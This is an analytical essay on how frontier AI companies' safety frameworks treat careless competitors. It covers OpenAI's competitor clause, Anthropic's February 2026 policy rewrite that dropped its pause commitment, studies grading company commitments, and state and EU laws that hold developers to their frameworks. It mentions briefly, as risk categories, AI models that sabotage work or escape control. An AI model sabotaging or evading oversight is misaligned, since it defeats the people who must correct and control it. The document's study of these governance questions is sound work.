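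The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

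OpenAI may have intended the narrower meaning all along. But it published that interpretation in the document that accompanied the release, so outsiders couldn't object beforehand. Schelling's warning about reinterpreted commitments fits this case well, and OpenAI didn't need a careless competitor to justify the narrower reading.

### Grading the promises

Individual cases can mislead, because people notice broken promises more readily than kept ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked sixteen companies against the eight commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest,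 with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple got four.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company gets no point for a precaution it keeps secret, which is a particular problem for security. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest scores. Eleven companies got zero, but some may have had protections they didn't describe, and some don't mainly develop models and have fewer weights to protect. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and the lower one fits the individual scores it reports. Two researchers first scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, so many questions required judgment.

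The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made no such models got full marks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited similar findings, with the strongest performance on labeling and the weakest on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues also gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that undermined it. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. The study can't distinguish a company that changed its behavior because of a promise from one that would have behaved the same way anyway.

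Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen to document a program against insider threats as part of its security standard. Even after narrowing it in May 2025, Anthropic may have promised more protection against insiders than its rivals did.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades what the companies promise rather than what they do. Its researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Eight companies appear in both studies:

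| Company | White House commitments (public evidence to the end of 2024) | Safety framework (text only, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so the lower scores on the right don't mean that companies behave better than they promise. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet, and a company with good unpublished practices would still get a low score. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate," which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise.

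In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and compared each change with the company's public account of the revision. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the important changes by his strict standard, and 30% by a looser one that accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment affected. They were also less open about weakened commitments, leaving 70% of them unclear by the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

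These figures need some caution because Zhu is the only author, Claude models did the initial coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. If a revision made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, he counted it as weaker. His collection also includes versions from after February 2026, so the totals don't describe this period alone. Anthropic appears more open than most developers, since it has published a marked-up comparison with every revision from version 2.2 onward. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

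### What an unused clause can mean

Defenders can say that the clauses did the public no harm during this period. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to do less if a rival was careless, but both companies added safeguards instead. Perhaps no rival met the conditions, or perhaps the companies would have kept their safeguards even if one had.

Critics can reply that the companies had ways to do less that were easier than invoking the clauses. OpenAI classified GPT-4.1 as below the frontier and interpreted its framework narrowly, while Anthropic changed the scope of a security standard. The companies could take these steps without a rival acting carelessly, and without having to assess the industry's total risk or make an embarrassing announcement.

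The critics' explanation accounts for more of what happened, since it covers the weakened commitments as well as the unused clauses. But there is no proof that any company weakened its commitments as a substitute for using its clause. There is no good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic was responding to a rival's poor safeguards in these cases, and a company might narrow a requirement because it found the requirement impractical. A clearer test would need a rival with an obviously dangerous and badly protected model, and a developer that was losing customers to that rival because of its own safeguards.

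If the critics are right, removing the competitor clauses would do little by itself. It would help more to make the requirements more precise and to require companies to announce a new interpretation before they rely on it.

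## February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing a dangerous model when the required safeguards aren't ready. Its competitor footnote had been an exception to that promise. Anthropic replaced the promise with a short list of things it will do regardless of what its rivals do, a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on how it will respond to competitors.

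By then Anthropic was finding its old thresholds hard to apply. On February 10, it had concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that it was relying on more subjective judgments than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

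Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and crossing the old threshold would mainly have required an explanation, not a pause. Both facts make it less likely that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were approaching it.

### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

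Version 3.0 has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and a recommendation for all frontier developers. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
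| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage work that people rely on it for, especially inside an AI company | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
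| Dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the model's behavior and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, malicious employees and the model itself won't cause a catastrophe |

The table's two columns are similar for known weapons and for sabotage, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but won't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for new weapons. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it thinks safety requires is therefore widest for the most dangerous models. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader fairly asked whether the public should expect a catastrophe if companies carry out only their own plans.

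Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for the coming months and years. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, but it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it.

The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small, which makes it harder to overlook total risk that rises through a series of small increases.

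Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises without giving up much. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the unilateral promises it did make.

### Starting low instead of high

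Anthropic must still delay a model in some circumstances, but only if the model is "highly capable." For now, Anthropic applies that term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help a well-funded team design a terrible new pathogen, but could not speed up AI research that much, would not qualify, so the lead condition would not require Anthropic to delay it even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else.

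Anthropic's duty for a highly capable model depends on what it knows about its competitors. Williams and Freund describe a reversal from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower to weaker ones that it may have to raise. The table shows this reversal in four situations.

| What Anthropic knows | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Required safeguards or a pause | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or a delay while the lead lasts |
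| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Required safeguards or a pause | At least as much protection overall as those competitors, or a delay |
| A competitor is crossing the threshold without equivalent safeguards, at serious risk to the world | May lower its safeguards, if it acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | Its own plan, with no duty to delay |
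| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Required safeguards or a pause | Its own plan, with no duty to delay |

The reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could make a case against a rival. Now it has to do more only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether either is true, and says it will use its best judgment. Such uncertainty will probably be the norm, because frontier developers keep their unreleased models secret.

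Another weakness of the promise to match careful competitors is that it gives no company a reason to adopt high standards first, though it could preserve them once they existed. If every developer made this promise, each would be waiting for strong evidence that all the others had already contained the risk, and none would have to start. The lead condition might help, but it lapses when a careless rival catches up.

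The milder matching pledge applies to a single safeguard at a single competitor, so it is easier to trigger. But it only binds Anthropic if the company can adopt the better safeguard at comparable or lower cost. If a rival built a monitoring system for $20 million, and Anthropic would have to spend $60 million because its own systems are different, Anthropic would not have to match it, even if it could easily afford to.

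In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and considers both their upsides and downsides "pretty low." He thinks solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He also avoided a stricter rule requiring Anthropic to pause unless it had proof that its rivals were careful, because that could commit the company to a very expensive step that nobody thought was a good idea.

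### When the case rests on marginal risk

Anthropic replaced the old footnote with a procedure. It applies when Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are imposing high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is relatively small. The company must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

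The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report themselves. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. This is stricter than the rule for rewriting the whole policy, under which the board only has to consult the trust.

Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major, so the same two executives could call it minor and approve the report on their own. Anthropic also doesn't publish a full Risk Report with every release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, but it isn't clear that the board and trust would have to approve a marginal-risk argument before that release. Another commenter pointed out that the executives have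 to explain whether the benefits outweigh the risks but don't have to act on their conclusion.

OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain more protective than the careless rival and to judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic's procedure has neither condition. Its minimum is Anthropic's unilateral plan, which is firmer on weapons, where it names specific protections, than on sabotage, where Anthropic mostly promises to report.

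### Karnofsky's case against the old promise

Karnofsky started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first policy, joined full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He thinks the old policy had design flaws that were getting worse as models improved. He denies that a new danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the rewrite.

His argument begins with the safeguards Anthropic would have needed next. People generally took the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers once models crossed the next thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for a company to build such security in that time while still developing models quickly. He cites the research organization RAND, which ranks security by the attackers it can withstand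 and wrote that its highest level was not currently possible. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant a long pause, or release limits tight enough to have a similar effect.

Karnofsky says this prospect did harm well before any model reached the threshold. When staff were preparing for ASL-3, they worked urgently towards a goal that was difficult but achievable. For the next level, they could either gamble on measures that probably wouldn't work or make ordinary improvements and hope the threshold was still far away. The people assessing the models also knew that one of their possible conclusions could badly damage the company. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards would be ready.

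A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if a company struggles to judge its models honestly when the result might force it to stop, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. Anthropic, the commenter said, had responded to this problem by committing itself to less. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like people's usual reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. This only partly answers the objection, since psychological pressure can also distort judgment.

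Under version 3.0, Anthropic still has reasons to avoid concluding that a model is highly capable, because it may then have to delay the model or let outsiders review a heavily redacted report. These consequences are much smaller than an open-ended pause, so by Karnofsky's reasoning they should distort Anthropic's judgment less.

He also describes what he calls the "grey zone," where a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Suppose experts think, based on the evidence, that there is a 20% chance a model could help somebody kill thousands of people. That risk is too high to call the model safe, but it probably wouldn't persuade a government to stop every company from building one like it. Anthropic's old promise required it to stop when it couldn't show that a model was safe, but raising an effective alarm would require convincing others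 that the model was dangerous.

Karnofsky gives one good example, the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic turned on as a precaution in May 2025. After nine months of significant effort to find out more, including a well-funded randomized controlled trial, there was no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a pause in such circumstances would look like a false alarm. He now regrets the tone of METR's 2023 escape clause, because it was written as if a developer could point to an immediate and unacceptable danger.

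Karnofsky also doubts that rivals would follow if Anthropic paused. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He adds that a company is more credible proposing that everyone stop when it is ahead than when it has fallen behind, so by pausing early Anthropic might make a pause for everyone less likely. His claim about the other companies is plausible, but he doesn't name them, and readers have only his word for it.

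Another commenter objected to this argument's division of companies into careful and careless, writing that a developer that moves as fast as a careless rival to keep up can no longer reasonably be called careful. That is too strong, since Anthropic could have better safeguards than a rival moving at the same speed. But Anthropic's argument for staying in the race depends on it remaining noticeably safer than its competitors, and its unilateral promises guarantee only some of that difference.

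### Why not keep the escape clause until it was needed?

Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause, drafted the new policy privately and introduced it only when it had to use its competitor footnote. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong, but gives several reasons against it:

- Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for the achievable goals on the Roadmap and one for the safeguards in the old policy. Anthropic would have had to tell them loudly to ignore the official one.
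- If the company used the footnote in today's political climate, he expects that nobody would be alarmed. Other developers would learn that they can discard a commitment once it becomes inconvenient, without anyone doing anything about it.
- A change at the last possible moment would look more like a race to the bottom than a revision made on principle, and that moment might come soon.
- Waiting would have prolonged the daily distortions he describes.

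The first reason is practical and fairly convincing. The second is a forecast about a reaction that nobody has been able to observe, because no company has publicly used such a clause. It also conflicts with METR's original proposal, which relied on the embarrassment of a public admission to keep developers from using the clause at all. If Karnofsky is right that few people would care about the admission, the prospect of making it would have done very little to deter developers.

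### A prediction about pauses

Karnofsky predicts that no policy of this kind will lead a frontier developer to stop on its own, or even to slow down by much, so he sees little harm in companies admitting this. He thinks a company that made the promise only to look good would abandon it once it became burdensome.

His prediction would be undermined only if a developer, acting alone, delayed substantially because of the framework. A pause after a security failure, under a law or by agreement with rivals would not contradict it. The rewrite also makes the prediction harder to test, since Anthropic can no longer pause because of a promise it has withdrawn.

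He thinks a company should pause alone in some circumstances, and has written a private document about them, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a commitment. A commenter who appeared to work at Anthropic similarly wrote that a company that paused would do so because it wanted to anyway. On this view, a company can use a framework to record its judgment or prepare for a decision, but the framework won't make it stop against its will.

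### Promises that people relied on

Much of the anger in February was about what Anthropic had let people believe. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but writes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause even if its competitors did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the LessWrong forum, went further in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had said the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. Habryka says he told them this goal was unachievable and they dismissed his doubts. He considers the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise, even though he thinks keeping the old security commitments would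 have wrecked the company and been in nobody's interest.

As evidence, he quoted an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that it did. Hubinger now replied that he had described the text accurately. He wrote that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a different matter, and that he had always said policies like this one depended on governments turning them into regulation.

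Habryka answered with the example of a hypothetical website that tells a worried user its privacy policy clearly forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The website described its policy correctly, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Similarly, people who asked when Anthropic would pause mostly wanted to know what the company would do, and the wording of a policy it could rewrite was only part of the answer.

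Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Habryka believes it also misled people about strategy. In his view, some people argued that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI and, because Anthropic had committed to preventing theft, dismissed the risk that China would steal the models.

Karnofsky was surprised by how few details the critics offered. He accepted that their claims were probably partly true, but he wanted to know who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. His request is reasonable, since most of the evidence is people's memory of private conversations. The misleading impression is hard to dispute, because Karnofsky admits it and Williams and Freund report that many readers shared it. It is much less certain how many people changed jobs or plans because of it.

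Defenders of the rewrite also pointed out that Karnofsky had never hidden his own view. One commenter quoted his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, which suggested that developers could stop keeping them if someone outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, but complained that other employees had not described the policy that way, and that a company whose commitment depended on its rivals could have stated that condition prominently.

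Even if a promise was a mistake and withdrawing it is the right decision, the company may still owe something to those who relied on it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not presume that a looser commitment is worse. That is sensible advice for judging a policy, but anyone deciding whether to believe Anthropic's next promise also has to consider how it treated the last one. Some presumption against loosening is therefore useful even if the new policy is better.

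### Was the promise ever meant to pay off?

Another commenter replied that the idea of a company pausing only if it already wanted to missed the purpose of a commitment. The commenter wrote that everyone had always known pausing would look like a bad idea in the middle of a race, and that Anthropic had committed in advance so that the race might not start. The commenter compared the rewrite to a nuclear power deciding, after a first strike, not to retaliate because retaliation would do no good. Retaliation would do no good by then, but the threat of it was supposed to prevent the strike.

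As Schelling argued about bargaining, a commitment can be valuable because it obliges someone to do what they would otherwise avoid. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less apt, because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would help a rival that wanted to overtake it. Nuclear deterrence is closer to the conditional promise in the example of two firms. An unconditional promise to pause could still influence rivals by persuading them that a careful industry was possible, but it would not punish them for being careless.

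Some critics also wanted Anthropic to keep the promise because a pause, or an open breach of the promise, might have alarmed the public and governments in a way that no report could. Williams and Freund agree that this had some value. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic found the danger unacceptably high, and then justified releasing the model, would provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause.

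Karnofsky's main reply is the grey zone. He also argues that the rewrite may lead regulators to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, which he thinks is correct. A commenter wished he had made that point the headline instead of a sentence deep in a long post. Others thought Anthropic should be saying loudly that competition was forcing it to give up safeguards it considered necessary. One of them argued that Anthropic's leaders had themselves helped to shape political will by speaking dismissively about pauses.

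Someone else in the thread listed what the company was already doing: funding political groups that support regulation, trying outside audits, opposing a ban on state AI laws and publishing more about its risks. The critic was grateful for the list and called the opposition to the ban clearly good, but thought almost nothing on it helped with the main problem, that companies were racing toward dangerous AI as fast as they could. Williams and Freund are gentler but conclude something similar: if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation than it has, even in a difficult political environment.

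### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite, mostly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. As they saw it, Anthropic had three:

1. Keep the promise and actually pause when the safeguards weren't ready. The company would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
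2. Keep the promise and use the footnote to go ahead anyway. The company would then have a motive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. Drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a commitment on paper that it won't honor. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public was losing less than it seemed. Williams and Freund valued the new reports, especially for covering models that outsiders can't see, and said no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

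Their argument is persuasive as a comparison of these three options, but the motive they identify in the second remains under version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small, and it still has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Under the new procedure, Anthropic must set out the argument and, when the argument is important enough, get the board and trust to agree.

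Their own suggestions also point toward at least one more option. Anthropic could have dropped the safeguards it considered impossible and replaced the promise to pause with expensive but achievable unconditional promises, such as fixed spending on security. Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 suggests this kind of promise works best. Anthropic instead put most of its new goals in the Roadmap, where it can change them.

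Williams and Freund remain worried about self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It has to use an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Karnofsky says the threshold for review should ideally be lower, but that a reviewer would have great power to criticize the company using secret information, that suitable organizations barely exist, and that many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff.

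### The revisions of spring and summer 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, it clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress refers to the progress of AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work twice as fast. Anthropic did not consider the change significant. It also added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which was already true and creates no obligation to pause.

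Version 3.2, from April 29, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside Anthropic's management. The trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. This addresses part of the complaint that the company was evaluating itself, although the trust isn't obliged to request a review. In version 3.3, from May 26, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording fits the danger better. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, from July 8.

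The Roadmap produced results quickly, but the first ones were modest. By April 2, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals: launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The company replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Because launching a project is much easier than making it work, the new goals will be a better test of whether publicly stated goals can push the company to improve safety as the threat of a pause once did.

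The value of the Risk Reports depends on their quality, which the policy does little to ensure. Karnofsky thinks the first ones are good and expects outsiders to compare companies' actual reports, so that a thorough one from Anthropic would put pressure on other companies. But he helped design the system, so independent reviewers' published opinions should count for more than his. When version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had tried external review only in a pilot covering one of the four kinds of threat it assesses, and a review of its current report was under way.

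Williams and Freund hoped other developers would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but feared they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The fear was reasonable, since many had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. One commenter argued that once no company is committed to showing that its models are safe before releasing them, releasing them without such proof becomes standard practice. Anthropic's industry recommendations are supposed to counter this, but another commenter thought a company that doesn't follow its own advice would have trouble persuading others to follow it.

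The frameworks published that spring fit both the hope and the fear. In April 2026, Meta promised reports with its test results and its reasons for releasing its most capable models, similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports. The same month, Google published a framework under which it can count its own marginal risk as low if other companies' safeguards are weak. These resemblances don't prove that Anthropic influenced either company. OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and developers had been weakening commitments in their frameworks before then, so a company could have loosened its policy in 2026 without Anthropic's example.

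## 2025 and 2026: laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The law was already in force in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start a year after California's, and the European Union has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that cites a careless rival to justify relaxing its commitments may now have to convince a regulator as well as its customers and staff.

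In California, a developer can still lawfully use a competitor clause to depart from its commitments if the clause is part of the framework the law covers and the developer meets the clause's conditions. But OpenAI put its clause in a separate voluntary policy, not in the framework it wrote to comply with the law, so the clause doesn't excuse a breach of that framework. The framework is vague enough, however, that OpenAI may rarely breach it.

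### What California enforces

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the archived text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

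The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the circumstances in which it updates the framework. The law sets no minimum for the safeguards and does not prevent a developer from making them depend on what rivals do. If a developer writes such a clause into its framework, complying with the framework includes following the clause. The state could therefore enforce the clause's conditions, such as a promise to remain more protective than a careless rival.

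A developer may also change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can apply the change immediately and without anyone's approval. This is less strict than Anthropic's 2024 policy, which required the company to publish a change before it took effect.

The law does limit one marginal-risk argument. A model's answers don't count toward catastrophic risk if the same information is already public in a similar form, but the public source must be something "other than a foundation model." So a developer can't discount a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot gives it too. But this limit might not help if users had copied the rival's answers onto a website, and it covers only information, not attacks a model carries out itself. The law also doesn't settle whether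 a model can "materially contribute" to a disaster that a rival's model already makes possible, so a developer could argue that its model doesn't.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed much larger fines than California's law. Lawmakers later cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Lawmakers also adopted California's revenue threshold. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so New York can demand more disclosure without passing another law.

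According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, one difference between the two laws is that New York's lets a developer argue that another person, company or factor caused the alleged harm. A developer could presumably use this provision to blame a competitor's unprotected model, but only as a defense after something had gone wrong. It would not permit the developer to weaken a safeguard beforehand.

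Illinois added outside checks when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Otherwise it closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same reasoning about competitor clauses should therefore apply in all three states, except that in Illinois an auditor would look at how a company had used its clause.

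Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter requires more than consistency with their own documents. Under Measure 4.2, signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). They must also put in place safeguards that keep those risks acceptable throughout the model's life (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). A rival's carelessness does not by itself justify a release under these measures. A signatory could still try to take rivals' models into account when it judges what is acceptable, but it must submit its framework to the EU AI Office, which can question the reasoning.

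The code contains two comparisons with other developers, one that can loosen a developer's obligations and one that can tighten them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, explains both. The first waives only the code's security requirements, and only for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This marginal-risk rule is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. The second requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If careful rivals improve their frameworks, a signatory may have to improve its own, so this requirement works a little like a matching pledge.

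| | Duty | Changing the framework | Checks and penalties | Start | Comparison with rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Yearly review; publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Not prohibited, but a rival model's answers don't count as public information |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California; a state agency can add disclosure duties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Similar to California; a developer may argue that someone else caused the harm |
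| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework and implement it | Yearly update | Yearly independent audit of compliance | January 2027 | Similar to California |
| EU code, safety chapter | Adopt a state-of-the-art framework and keep risks acceptable | Assessment at least yearly, and after material changes | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Relaxes security for models less capable than a downloadable one |

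### Where the clauses ended up

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, and named it as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document has no competitor clause and no section on marginal risk. If a model's risk is still above an acceptable level after safeguards, OpenAI will not deploy it until added safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. The framework keeps the fixed 2021 baseline for weapons.

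OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two policies that largely overlap. If it used the clause to weaken a filter, it would be following its voluntary policy, but it would still be breaking California law if the remaining risk was unacceptable under its legal policy.

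That test is hard to fail, however, because OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides what is acceptable through a "holistic" judgment. Its risk assessments may draw on market analyses, so a rival's badly protected model could influence the decision even without an escape clause. The new document's top tier for biological weapons closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the document omits a major restraint, the promise to halt development. It only requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before OpenAI may approve a model for further development.

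It is also uncertain whether a company can decide which of its policies the law covers. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI must comply with both the Preparedness Framework and its separate document. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't resolve the question, because it predates that document's publication.

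Anthropic separated its documents earlier, shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It said the new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, as well as the company's testing, safeguards, model-weight security and incident response. It mentioned no competitor clause in that description, but this is only weak evidence that the framework has none, because Anthropic's 2024 summary of its policy changes also omitted the competitor footnote.

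Two months later Anthropic put its new commitments on competitors in an appendix to its voluntary policy. Anthropic promises there to delay a model when it has a clear lead and to match careful rivals. If those promises appear only in the voluntary policy, and the law covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could abandon them without breaching that framework. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, permits weaker safeguards, so leaving it out of the legal document makes that document stricter.

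SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework the law requires them to publish. A company that claimed to be following a voluntary promise after it had stopped could be fined for the claim.

### A weaker filter under SB 53

Suppose company A's legal framework requires a filter that stops nearly all attempts to get help with biological weapons. Company B releases an equally capable model with hardly any filter. A is about to launch a new model, but its filter isn't ready, and it decides to launch with a weaker one because of B's release. What A must publish depends on the terms of its framework.

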